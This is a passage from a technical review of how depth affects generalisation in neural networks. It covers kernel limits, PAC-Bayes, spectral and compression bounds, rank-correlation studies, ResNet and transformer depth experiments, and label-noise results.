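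The answer depends on the activation φ, scaled so that φ(z)² averages 1 for a standard Gaussian z. Let A and A′ be the averages of φ(z) and of its slope, and let B′ be the average squared slope. If A is not zero, the infinitely deep network takes a majority vote in all the cases studied so far, including the ReLU. If A and A′ are both zero, it copies the label of the nearest training example. If A is zero and A′ is not, every training example votes with a weight that falls with its distance r from the new input roughly as

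1 / r^α, where α = −2 ln(A′²) / ln(B′).

The power law comes from two stages. While two inputs are close, each layer multiplies the difference between their correlation and 1 by about B′. Once they are far apart, each layer multiplies the correlation by about A′². Closer inputs spend more layers in the first stage, so their correlation shrinks less by the last layer.

The classifier is consistent if α equals the dimension d of the data. For d = 2, the activation (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 meets this condition, with A′² = 1/2 and B′ = 2. An example at a tenth of the distance then has a hundred times the weight. If α is larger than d, the nearest examples dominate, and if it is smaller, distant examples have too much influence.

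Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, so no classifier can have a test error below 10%. The nearest-neighbour network's test error approaches 18%, because either the copied label or the new one may be wrong. A majority vote has an error equal to the share of the smaller class. The consistent network's test error approaches 10%, even though it fits every wrong label in its training data. The gap between its training and test errors also approaches 10 points, but a smaller gap would not make its predictions better.

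This result shows that infinite depth need not cause harmful overfitting, but it holds only when the activation matches the dimension of the data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite work showing that the error of such classifiers falls only logarithmically with n, and they leave open whether the result extends to finite networks. In regression, where the size of the output matters, these networks still fail because they predict values near 0 almost everywhere.

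### The predicted effect on the gap

The theory predicts different trends in different settings. At a fixed number of examples, the gap of a plain, infinitely wide ReLU network grows with L because its kernel loses information about the input. For residual networks with corrections of size 1/L, the kernel theory predicts almost no change in the gap. A bias towards low rank should reduce the gap when the true function is simple and the extra directions are noise. With too much weight decay or too little training, the same bias raises both training and test error, and the gap may stay small.

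*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* states that adding a residual block lowers the expected loss on new data if the possible gain from the block, plus any further gain from training, exceeds twice a norm-based generalisation bound. The theorem applies to whichever network has the lower training loss, the trained one or a slightly modified version of the old one, and does not analyse SGD.

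Most precise results about gradient descent require networks much wider than they are deep. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) explains that in plain ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width, the kernel can change substantially in a single training step, by an amount that grows exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio L/h. The features are then no longer fixed, and the predictions above need not hold. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, go further and argue that the kernel regime cannot explain the performance of wide, deep networks.

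## Bounds computed on trained networks of different depths

One can check directly whether a bound's growth with depth is realistic by training networks of several depths, computing the bound for each and comparing it with the measured error. Dziugaite and Roy did this in 2017, with what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples.

### Digit classifiers with one to three hidden layers

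The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in MNIST. Dziugaite and Roy trained each network with SGD on 55,000 images and then searched for the posterior with the smallest PAC-Bayes bound. Their posterior is a Gaussian in which each weight has its own mean w_i and variance s_i. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights w_i⁰, with the same variance λ for every weight. The KL divergence between the two is

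KL = ½ Σ [ s_i/λ − 1 − ln(s_i/λ) + (w_i − w_i⁰)²/λ ],

where the sum runs over all weights. A weight that keeps the prior's mean and variance adds nothing. A weight adds to the sum if training moves it, or if the network needs it to be more precise than a random draw from the prior. Halving the standard deviation of a weight's noise, for example, adds 0.32.

The table gives the results for all six networks trained on correct labels. "Noisy networks" are networks drawn from the posterior, which are the ones the bound covers.

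| Hidden layers × width | Weights | KL divergence | Bound | Test error, noisy networks | Test error, SGD network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.186 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.201 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
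| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

At width 600, each extra layer adds about 1,350 to the KL divergence. The noisy networks have a training error between 0.027 and 0.029 in all six cases, so almost all the differences between the bounds come from the KL divergence. If every further layer also added 1,350, the bound for ten hidden layers would be about 0.35, still below the error rate of random guessing.

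Depth seems to raise this bound in its own right, since the rise also appears when the deeper network has fewer weights. The network with two layers of 300 units has 31% fewer weights than the network with one layer of 600, but its KL divergence is 13% higher and its bound is 0.170 instead of 0.161. The network with two layers of 600 units likewise has a higher bound than the network with one layer of 1,200, despite having 12% fewer weights. The deeper network is also narrower in both comparisons. Throughout the table, narrower networks have lower bounds than wider ones of the same depth, so the difference in width should have lowered the deeper network's bound.

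The number of weights does have some effect. A second hidden layer adds 1,390 to the KL divergence at width 600 and 2,581 at width 1,200, where it has four times as many weights. One possible reason that depth increases the KL divergence is that noise passes through more layers, so each weight has to be more precise. Dziugaite and Roy do not divide the KL divergence between layers, or between movement and precision, so their results cannot confirm this.

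The rise in the bound does not correspond to any measured overfitting. For the noisy networks of width 600, the gap between training and test error stays at about 0.005 at all three depths. The SGD networks make almost no training errors, so their gap falls as their test error falls from 0.018 to 0.013. That drop is no larger than the sampling uncertainty of about 0.005 that Dziugaite and Roy give for these test errors, so the table is better evidence that test error did not rise than that it fell. The table also covers only three depths at one width, with one result per architecture and no repeated runs.

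The search may also have found a worse posterior for deeper networks. It was limited to posteriors with independent noise in each weight. Dziugaite and Roy point out that groups of strongly dependent weights limit how broad such a posterior can be. They add that larger networks have more symmetries, so the best possible bounds could be much smaller.

Even so, these bounds depend far less on depth than the VC dimension does. The best known upper limit on the VC dimension rises from 26 million with one hidden layer to 121 million with three, a factor of 4.7, while the KL divergence rises by a factor of 1.5.

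Dziugaite and Roy also tried an older Rademacher bound based on the path norm, for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units. They started training from unusually small weights because ordinary initial weights already made the bound vacuous. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, because the path norm grew faster than the margins. The bound's explicit factor of 2^L is only 4 here, so depth contributed little to the failure. A strong penalty on the path norm kept the bound below 1 but left training error at 20% to 30%.

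### Rank correlations when only depth varies

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 complexity measures on a much larger set of networks. They used three values each for depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and the optimiser, which gave 2,187 convolutional networks. They trained these on CIFAR-10 until the training loss reached 0.01, and excluded the networks that did not reach it (fewer than 5%).

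Jiang and colleagues fixed the other six settings and compared the three networks that differed only in depth. A pair of networks scores +1 if the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap. The average score over all such pairs is a rank correlation, which would be +1 for an ideal measure and about 0 for one unrelated to the gap.

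| Measure | Main ingredients | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | architecture only | −0.909 |
| Spectral bound | product of spectral norms, sums over layers, margin | −0.908 |
| Path norm | squared weights multiplied along each path | +0.934 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | squared length of all weights, tolerated noise | +0.546 |
| Magnitude-aware noise measure | tolerated noise relative to each weight | +0.896 |

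The number of parameters always rises with depth in these networks, so its correlation of −0.909 means that the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of comparisons. Nearly all the networks had a training accuracy above 99%, so a smaller gap also meant a lower test error. Any measure that rises at every step in depth gets the same score of −0.909, and one that falls at every step gets +0.909. The spectral bound's score means that the bound almost always rose with depth.

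Depth also affected the gap more clearly than the other settings did. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The correlation between this ranking and the true one was 0.717 when depth varied and between 0.360 and 0.657 for the other settings. Five repetitions gave almost the same results. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the deeper network had the smaller gap in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, when training stopped at a looser training loss of 0.1, the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 88% of comparisons.

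These networks, however, differ in the number of weights as well as the number of layers. Jiang and colleagues built them from two, four or eight identical blocks. Each block has three convolutions, and one more convolution follows the last block, so L is 7, 13 or 25. Going from two blocks to eight increases the number of weights about sixfold.

More importantly, each block starts with a 3-by-3 convolution that halves the height and width of the image. Before the final averaging step, a unit in the two-block network depends on a patch of only 7 by 7 pixels. With four blocks, the patch is 31 by 31 pixels, almost the whole 32-by-32 image. The shallow networks can hardly use the overall shape of an object, which could explain much of their larger gap. The experiment is good evidence about how the measures rank these architectures, but weaker evidence that depth itself improves generalisation.

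### Why spectral and PAC-Bayes measures disagree

The spectral measure comes from a theorem for convolutional networks that Pitas and colleagues proved in 2017. Apart from logarithmic terms, it is

( 84B Σ k_i√c_i )² · s₁²s₂²⋯s_L² · Σ (‖W_i‖_F²/s_i²) / γ²,

where B limits the length of the inputs, k_i is the side length of the filters in layer i, c_i is its number of channels, s_i is its spectral norm and γ is the margin. The bound on the error contains the square root of this quantity divided by n, so for similar layers it has the familiar explicit factor of L^(3/2).

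Jiang and colleagues suspected that some of these terms were artefacts of the proof, so they tested simpler versions. The correlation with depth was still −0.908 without the squared sum at the front, and −0.909 for the product of squared spectral norms alone. Removing the explicit depth factor would therefore not have corrected the ranking of these networks, because the norm product alone puts them in the wrong order.

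The correlation did reverse sign, to +0.909, when Jiang and colleagues took the Lth root of the product and multiplied it by L. This gives the sum of squared spectral norms after all layers are rescaled to have the same norm. Suppose the squared norms are all 10 in a 7-layer network and all 2 in a 25-layer one. The product rises from 10 million to about 34 million, but the rescaled sum falls from 70 to 50.

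The rescaled sum ranks depths correctly only because it falls as layers are added, so the change of sign does not mean that it measures complexity well. At a fixed depth, rescaling never changes the order of two networks, so the correlations for the other settings stay the same. They are all negative, including −0.724 for dropout and −0.722 for the learning rate.

The PAC-Bayes measure is

‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10,

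where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of all weights. The first term has the same form as the KL divergence in the proof of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, but that proof derives the noise level σ from the spectral norms. Jiang and colleagues instead added noise to each trained network and searched for the largest σ that kept the average training error at or below 10%. Their σ reflects how noise actually passes through the network, without assuming that every layer stretches it as much as possible.

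The resulting measure agreed with the gap in about 77% of comparisons across depth. Its two components, the squared length of the weights and 1/σ², had correlations with the gap of +0.330 and +0.200. So the deeper networks tended to have a smaller squared length, despite having more weights, and to tolerate slightly more noise.

The magnitude-aware version adds noise in proportion to the size of each weight. Its correlation of +0.896 is for 1/σ′² alone, where σ′ is the largest relative noise that the network tolerates. In at least nine out of ten comparisons, the deeper network tolerated more relative noise than the shallower one. One would expect it to tolerate less if noise grew at every layer by the full spectral norm.

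No theorem gives a guarantee from 1/σ′² alone. The corresponding PAC-Bayes bound also adds a term for every weight, and its reported results conflict. With the prior centred at zero, its correlation with the gap across depth is +0.902 in one appendix table and −0.907 in the table of averages over five runs. The spread between runs is about 0.004, so chance cannot explain the difference. The second table lists +0.902 for a variant with a different name, which suggests that the two tables' labels do not match. The negative value fits the published formula better, because with six times as many weights the sum falls only if the average term shrinks to less than a sixth of its size.

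PAC-Bayes quantities therefore do not consistently rise or fall with depth. In the digit networks of Dziugaite and Roy, the KL divergence rose at every step while test error fell, so the rank correlation between them would be −1. In the networks of Jiang and colleagues, the PAC-Bayes measure usually fell with depth. The experiments differ in architecture, data and type of noise, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences. The spectral bound is more predictable, because it rises whenever a new layer increases the norm product by more than it reduces the rest of the formula.

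### How much a correct ranking proves

The path norm had the highest correlation in the table. Jiang and colleagues compute it by squaring all weights, passing an input of ones through the network and adding up the outputs. The path norm fell with depth in at least 92% of comparisons. Its correlation is only slightly higher than the +0.909 that any quantity falling steadily with depth would reach, so on depth alone it adds little to the rule that deeper networks in this set generalise better.

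Jiang and colleagues found other signs that depth accounts for much of what such measures predict. Across all the networks, a measure that used only the depth and was otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.362 with the gap, close to the path norm's 0.373. When the paper computes the correlation separately for each of the seven settings and averages the results, the path norm does better, with 0.311 compared with 0.11 for the depth-only measure.

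They also calculated how much information a measure gives about which of two networks has the larger gap when one setting is already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the path norm scores 0.10 to 0.13 when the known setting is something other than depth, but only 0.03 when it is depth. The spectral bound scores 0.20 to 0.28 and 0.08 respectively. This score ignores the direction of a relationship, so the spectral bound counts as informative because it reliably ranks the two networks in the wrong order.

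*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that averages of this kind can hide failures. An average correlation of 0.8, for instance, could come from a measure that ranks every pair correctly in 90% of conditions and every pair wrongly in the other 10%. A theory that explains generalisation should not fail completely in one condition in ten. The paper proposed judging a measure by its worst performance over many experimental conditions, an idea taken from distributional robustness.

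In a 2020 review, Valle-Pérez and Louis report that some PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures, which assess how much the loss rises when the weights change, had good average correlations when Dziugaite and colleagues varied depth or width. But every one of them failed in a significant number of experiments. The +0.546 and +0.896 that Jiang and colleagues found are also averages, so they don't establish that the same measures would rank depths correctly for other data or training settings.

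Valle-Pérez and Louis's review found that most families of proven bounds have the wrong trend with depth. All the norm-based and margin bounds it covers increase with the number of layers, most of them exponentially. Bounds based on the NTK also grow with depth, though they hardly change with width in wide networks. Bounds based on stability, meaning how little the trained network changes when one training example changes, could in principle reflect architecture, but the review knew of no tests of this. It also noted that several measures not derived from a theorem followed the error better than the proven bounds. One was the effective dimensionality studied by Maddox and colleagues, which counts the directions in weight space in which the loss curves sharply.

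### A bound on functions instead of weights

Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed a PAC-Bayes bound that uses P(S), the probability that a network with random weights labels every example in the training set S correctly, instead of comparing weights. Suppose one draws random networks until one fits the data, then uses that network for predictions. The posterior is then the prior restricted to networks that fit. On those networks, its density is 1/P(S) times that of the prior, so the KL divergence is exactly ln(1/P(S)).

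The training error is zero, and kl(0‖q) equals −ln(1 − q). Their theorem has the form one would expect from putting these two facts into the PAC-Bayes inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and 1 − η over the draw of the network,

−ln(1 − test error) < [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η) ] / (n − 1).

The term ln(1/η) is the price of a guarantee for the single network drawn, instead of an average over the posterior.

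If random networks were equally likely to produce every labelling of 10,000 examples, P(S) would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would be about 0.50, the error of guessing. If the correct labelling instead had probability e^(−500), the bound would be about 0.05. The bound is small when random networks are already biased towards labellings like the correct one.

This formula contains neither L nor a sum over layers, so depth affects the bound only if it changes how likely a random network is to produce the right labels. Valle-Pérez and Louis also prove that the KL divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than the one between the corresponding distributions over weights. Comparing functions therefore removes the KL divergence that comes from the network's symmetries.

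They tested the effect of depth by training convolutional networks with different numbers of hidden layers on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes. All the networks reached zero training error, and the bound closely followed changes in test error as the number of layers varied. The bound of Dziugaite and Roy, by contrast, moved in the opposite direction to test error on another two-class version of MNIST. The two experiments used different architectures and amounts of data, so the contrast is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of replacing weights with functions.

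A bound of this type should still rise with depth when depth does harm. In a very deep plain ReLU network with random weights, almost all inputs produce nearly the same output. Such a network rarely splits its training examples evenly between the two labels, so for balanced classes P(S) should become very small and the bound should grow. This growth would come from the loss of information that kernel theory predicts, not from an artefact of the proof.

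Valle-Pérez and Louis give a further reason to expect the bound to rank networks correctly when the number of training examples, n, is large. In many experiments, test error falls roughly as n^(−α), where α depends mainly on the data and only weakly on the architecture. If the average error follows this law with α between 0 and 1, and its variation meets some further conditions, the bound for large n is about 1/(1 − α) times the error, or twice the error when α = 0.5. Two networks of different depth but the same α would then have bounds in the same ratio as their errors.

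The theorem is rigorous for a network drawn from the posterior, but the computed values have weaker support. SGD does not sample from the posterior, although Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which SGD and posterior sampling produced similar distributions of functions. They calculated P(S) for infinitely wide networks, using a kernel estimated from random samples and a further approximation for the probability itself. This last approximation appears to cause systematic errors. The method also cannot reflect the effect of width or the optimiser.

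A broader comparison covered 19 architectures, including several ResNets and other modern networks, on five image datasets. With 15,000 examples, the architectures with higher bounds tended to have higher test errors. This supports using the bound to compare architectures in general, but it does not isolate the effect of depth, because the architectures also differ in many other ways.

### Compression bounds and language models

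A network that has a short description also has a guarantee. Valle-Pérez and Louis state the basic result for a prior over a countable set of functions. If a code fixed before training describes a classifier in K bits, and the classifier makes no training errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ [ K ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ] / n.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a description of K = 10,000 bits gives a bound of 0.14. Depth affects this bound only through K. Doubling the number of layers doubles K if every layer needs its own equally long description, but K may stay the same if the deeper network compresses better.

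In 2018, Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on large image collections. Two years later, Valle-Pérez and Louis noted that nobody had yet studied how those bounds correlate with the true error.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues extended the approach to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They restricted training so that relatively few numbers described all the weight changes, and they smoothed the predictions to keep the loss bounded. Larger models had better bounds in their experiments because they compressed better. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens, the word fragments that a model predicts, instead of whole documents. This greatly increased n, and they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models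 with up to 70 billion parameters.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi and colleagues derive a bound on the generalization gap that depends on the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss and the error caused by storing the weights at limited precision. When developers divide a computing budget optimally between model size and data, the number of parameters per token stays about constant as models grow. The other two quantities fall, so the bound falls too.

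These results contradict the idea that guarantees must get worse as networks get larger, but they do not isolate depth. Larger language models usually have more layers and wider layers, and compute-optimal ones are also trained on more data. A larger model can also have fewer layers. In the Pythia family, the model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers, while the one with a billion has 16. A test of depth would have to compare models with the same width, data and final training loss, and report how the length of the compressed description changes with L.

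More recent computations leave the same gap. In 2026, Bazinet and colleagues computed surrogate bounds for networks that differ in task, data and architecture, so their results can't show how the bounds change with depth. Li and Xu compared ResNets of several depths the same year, but their complexity measure was too large to give a non-vacuous bound at any depth.

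## Measured overfitting in networks of different depths

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015), which introduced ResNets, reports the best-known case in which extra depth seemed to cause overfitting. He and colleagues trained ResNets with 20 to 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10. Test error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to an average of 6.61% over five runs at 110 layers, but was 7.93% at 1,202 layers. The 1,202-layer network misclassified fewer than 0.1% of its training images, and the 110-layer network had a similar training error, so from 110 to 1,202 layers the generalisation gap and the test error both grew by about 1.3 percentage points. The number of parameters grew from 1.7 million to 19.4 million. He and colleagues attributed the higher test error to overfitting and suggested that the larger network may be unnecessarily large for such a small dataset.

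### The 1,202-layer network trained again

In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with a longer training schedule. Their 1,202-layer network had a test error of 6.67%, compared with 6.41% for their 110-layer network, a difference of 26 images out of 10,000. In the five runs from 2015, the test error of the 110-layer network had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, so two runs would typically differ by about 0.2 points by chance. The replication is therefore weak evidence that the deeper network was worse. Huang and colleagues also held out 5,000 images and reported the test error from the point in training with the lowest error on those images, which limits the effect of any overfitting late in training.

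They then trained both networks with stochastic depth, a method that skips random blocks at each training step, passing their inputs on unchanged. The chance of keeping a block falls from nearly 1 at the first block to 0.5 at the last, so the 1,202-layer network uses about 450 of its 600 blocks per training step on average. At test time it uses all of them. Trained this way, the deeper network had the lower test error, 4.91% compared with 5.25%.

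A change to the blocks themselves had a similar effect. In the original ResNet, a ReLU acts on the sum of each block's input and its correction. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved this ReLU to the start of the next correction, so the sum passes to the next block unchanged. They also moved batch normalisation, which rescales values over the current batch of examples, so the new blocks contain the same components in a different order. The table compares test errors on CIFAR-10, and the last two rows give medians of five runs.

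| Training and design | Shallower network | Test error | Deeper network | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet, 2015 | 110 layers | 6.61% | 1,202 layers | 7.93% |
| Replication, 2016 | 110 layers | 6.41% | 1,202 layers | 6.67% |
| Stochastic depth | 110 layers | 5.25% | 1,202 layers | 4.91% |
| Original order of operations | 164 layers | 5.93% | 1,001 layers | 7.61% |
| New order of operations | 164 layers | 5.46% | 1,001 layers | 4.92% |

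With 50,000 training images, a thousand-layer network can do better or worse than a shallower one. The result depends on how the deeper network passes signals and how it is trained, even when its number of layers and parameters stays the same.

The original network may still have overfitted. Huang and colleagues describe stochastic depth as a regulariser, and a regulariser helps most when a network overfits. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, it did not improve a 152-layer network. But stochastic depth also made training easier. Huang and colleagues found larger gradients reaching the first layers throughout training. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of easier training from that of regularisation.

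The reordered blocks also had two effects. The training loss of the 1,001-layer network fell very slowly at first with the original order. The new order made it fall quickly and end lower than in any other network that He and colleagues tried, which suggests easier optimisation. At 164 layers, the new order ended with a slightly higher training loss but a lower test error, which suggests regularisation.

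The same reversal occurred on ImageNet. With the original blocks, a 200-layer network had a lower training error than a 152-layer one but a higher validation error (21.8% compared with 21.3%), which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting. With the new blocks, the 200-layer network had the lower validation error (20.7% compared with 21.1%).

Even the largest of these penalties is small compared with the depth factors in the bounds. Going from 110 layers to 1,202 multiplies √L by 3.3 and L^(3/2) by 36, but the measured gap in the 2015 experiment grew by a factor of about 1.2. Even if the bounds are loose, overfitting as strong as these factors suggest would be easy to detect.

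### Plain networks that fail to train

The 2015 paper also reports a different failure, in networks without the connections that carry each block's input past the block. A 56-layer network of this kind had a higher error than a 20-layer one on both the training and test images, and a 110-layer one had an error above 60%.

On ImageNet, the validation error of plain networks rose from 27.94% at 18 layers to 28.54% at 34, while that of ResNets with the same depths and no extra parameters fell from 27.88% to 25.03%. The 34-layer plain network also had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training. It can represent everything the shallower network can, by copying its 18 layers and having the others pass their input on unchanged, but training failed to find a solution at least that good. Three times as many training steps did not solve the problem.

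This is an optimisation failure, so it is no evidence that deeper networks overfit.

### U-shaped test loss

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, avoided this problem by studying networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They trained ResNets of 18 depths, from 10 to 100 layers, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each network had four stages. The first stage had 8, 16, 32 or 64 channels, and the number doubled at each later stage. They trained every network with squared loss and the same learning-rate schedule for 500 passes through the data, using three random seeds for each setting.

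At widths 16, 32 and 64, training loss was close to zero, while test loss first fell with depth and then rose. Because training loss hardly changed, the gap between training and test loss widened as test loss rose. At width 8, training loss did not reach zero even in very deep networks, and test loss levelled off instead of rising. Test loss also rose with depth when networks of width 32 were trained on only 5,000 images, though there was only one run at each depth.

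This is the most direct evidence that depth can increase the generalisation gap at a fixed width, but adding layers also adds parameters. Estimated from their layers, the networks of width 64 grow from about 5 million parameters at 10 layers to about 60 million at 100. More parameters do not always hurt, since widening the same networks also adds parameters and lowered the test error. But enlarging the filters in networks of 10 and 18 layers raised the test loss, so extra capacity can hurt even without extra depth.

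Part of the measured rise may come from the position of the added layers. Beyond 30 layers, Nichani and colleagues put every additional block into the third stage, where the image is a quarter of its original height and width. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, networks with extra blocks in the third stage had a higher test loss than networks with extra blocks in the first.

Nichani and colleagues report no optimisation difficulties, because every network except the narrowest reached nearly zero training loss. The choice of training method can still matter in such cases. The 1,202-layer ResNet also fitted almost all its training images, yet a different method could change its test error by several points. Using one learning-rate schedule for all depths may suit some depths better than others.

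Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found a more favourable trend with the same amount of data and a similar schedule. They split CIFAR-10 in half in three different ways and trained a network on each half. The variance measures how much predictions change from one training set to another. The squared bias is the loss of the average prediction, and the two add up to the expected test loss. Going from 18 to 34 and 50 layers usually lowered the bias and raised the variance. The variance rose by only about 0.01, so test loss usually fell.

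The rise in variance is a sign of the tendency the bounds describe, because it means deeper networks depend more on the particular examples they are trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that very deep networks might do worse for this reason. They tested networks of up to 50 layers and used weight decay, which Nichani and colleagues do not mention. Either difference could help explain why only one of the two studies found that depth did harm.

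Other results cast doubt on whether the U-shape holds for all networks that fit their data. Nichani and colleagues argue that training loss was not close to zero in the experiments where depth helped. Yet the 1,001-layer network with reordered blocks had the lowest training loss in its study and still beat the 164-layer one. In the 2,187 networks of Jiang and colleagues, nearly all of which fitted their training data, the deeper network usually had the smaller gap. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (2020) varied width from 5 to 30 channels and depth from 5 to 50 residual blocks on CIFAR-10. Once networks had memorised the training set, extra width improved test accuracy more than extra depth did.

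### Why test loss can rise without noise

Depth can do harm even when there are no wrong labels to memorise. Nichani and colleagues demonstrate this with infinitely wide convolutional networks that have no ReLUs, so they compute only linear functions of the pixels at any depth. Many linear functions w·x fit a small training set exactly. Gradient descent picks the one with the smallest value of

wᵀ Θ⁻¹ w,

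where Θ is a matrix that depends on the depth and the architecture.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the correct output is their sum, and the only training example is the image (1, 1) with the label 2. If Θ treats the pixels equally, training produces the correct weights, (1, 1). If Θ is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, training produces the weights (1.5, 0.5), which fit the example just as well but give 1.5 instead of 1 for the image (1, 0).

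In a shallow network that averages over the image before its last layer, Θ favours weights that add up many pixels. In a very deep network with zeros around the border of the image, Θ treats every pixel separately. At intermediate depths it combines neighbouring pixels, which suits images better. Nichani and colleagues tested this on 100 images of the digits 0 and 1, using labels that a linear function fits exactly. They trained on 10 images at a time and measured the loss on all 100. As depth increased, the loss fell and then rose, and it was lowest close to the depth at which Θ best matched the correct weights.

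The rise in this example comes entirely from a worse choice among linear functions. It could be called overfitting under a broad definition, but label noise doesn't cause it, because the labels have none.

In their experiments with plain convolutional networks, which had no residual connections or downsampling, test accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain depth on CIFAR-10 and on small versions of ImageNet pictures. With two or five classes, it kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%. It approached the accuracy of a fully connected network, which has no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours, and sometimes dropped below it. The deep networks seem to lose the advantage of convolution, perhaps in much the same way that infinitely deep kernels lose information about their inputs.

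Nichani and colleagues found the same U-shape for kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks with ReLUs, trained on 250 pictures of planes and 250 of trucks. These kernels fit the training data exactly at every depth and involve no random initial weights, so neither failed training nor an unlucky seed can explain the rise.

### Depth and wrong labels

Wrong labels make overfitting easier to measure, because a network that fits them learns something false. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that standard networks can fit completely random labels with the same training settings used for correct ones. Experiments with random labels can measure how much networks of different depths can memorise, but the networks' test error is no better than guessing at any depth. Testing whether memorising does more harm in deeper networks requires training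 sets in which only some labels are wrong.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer ResNet still reached 85% accuracy with 10 random labels per correct label, and it lost accuracy more slowly as noise increased than convolutional networks with 4 and 6 layers did. On MNIST, networks with one or more hidden layers lost accuracy more slowly than a network with none, and a 4-layer convolutional network did better still. They chose the best of four learning rates at each noise level, so poor tuning is less likely to explain these differences than in most comparisons.

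These results count against the idea that deeper networks are always more vulnerable to noise, but the networks differ in type and size as well as depth. The noisy examples were copies of the same images with different labels, so no classifier could have fitted all of them. The experiment therefore mainly tests how well networks average out contradictory labels, and it can't show what happens after a network has memorised every wrong label.

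*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) compared overfitting at different depths, but only in shallow networks. All the networks fitted every noisy label. Their error on correctly labelled test data rose in proportion to the share of wrong training labels when the inputs had low dimension, but stayed close to zero under moderate noise when the dimension was high. Three-layer networks trained on 500 examples showed almost the same pattern as two-layer networks. Because the depths differed by only one layer, the result can't rule out an effect in deeper networks.

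Experiments on width show that measured overfitting can depend heavily on the experimental setting. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) reports that with enough label noise, test loss eventually rises again as networks get wider. The rise occurred with 5% of the training data, but not with 50% on MNIST or 20% on CIFAR-10. Stronger weight decay made it worse. An experiment on depth that uses one noise level and one amount of data could therefore miss a real effect, or find one that disappears with more examples.

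The most recent work on random labels also varies width instead of depth. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks with three convolutional layers and one hidden layer, using eight widths and five amounts of data. The width needed to memorise random labels grew roughly as n^0.4. Networks that had memorised the same random labels from different initial weights made different predictions on new images, while networks trained on true labels largely agreed with each other.

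Memorising each example also took fewer passes over the data when there were more examples. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed a + b/n, where n is the number of training images. For random labels, a was about 35 and b about 75,000, which gives 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. Repeating these measurements at different depths would show whether SGD can use the extra capacity, as measured by VC dimension, of deeper networks with the same number of parameters.

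### Transformers of different shapes

Researchers can compare transformers, the networks behind current language models, at different depths but equal size by trading width for depth. The number of parameters grows roughly as Lh², where L is the number of layers and h is the width, so a model with four times as many layers has about as many parameters if it is half as wide.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a 9-layer model, each with 1.01 billion parameters (excluding word embeddings) and the same amount of computation. The deeper model was consistently better. The developers had not yet established at what depth the benefit ends.

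In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers with between 17 million and 7 billion parameters and found that adding layers eventually raises the loss. A model with 64 layers had a loss 0.12 nats higher than one with 32 layers, so on average it gave the correct next token a probability about 11% lower. The two models were close in size, at 6.38 and 6.86 billion parameters. In their fitted formula, loss starts to rise beyond a critical depth proportional to h^0.44, where h is the width, so doubling the width raises the critical depth by only about 36%.

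The two results are compatible, since the best depth for a large model could lie between 9 and 64 layers. Neither is good evidence about overfitting. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, and a model cannot have memorised a passage before training on it. In such training, the loss on the training text is almost the same as the loss on new text. If a deeper model has a higher loss than a shallower one, it has learned less from the same text, and the generalisation gap may be close to zero for both.

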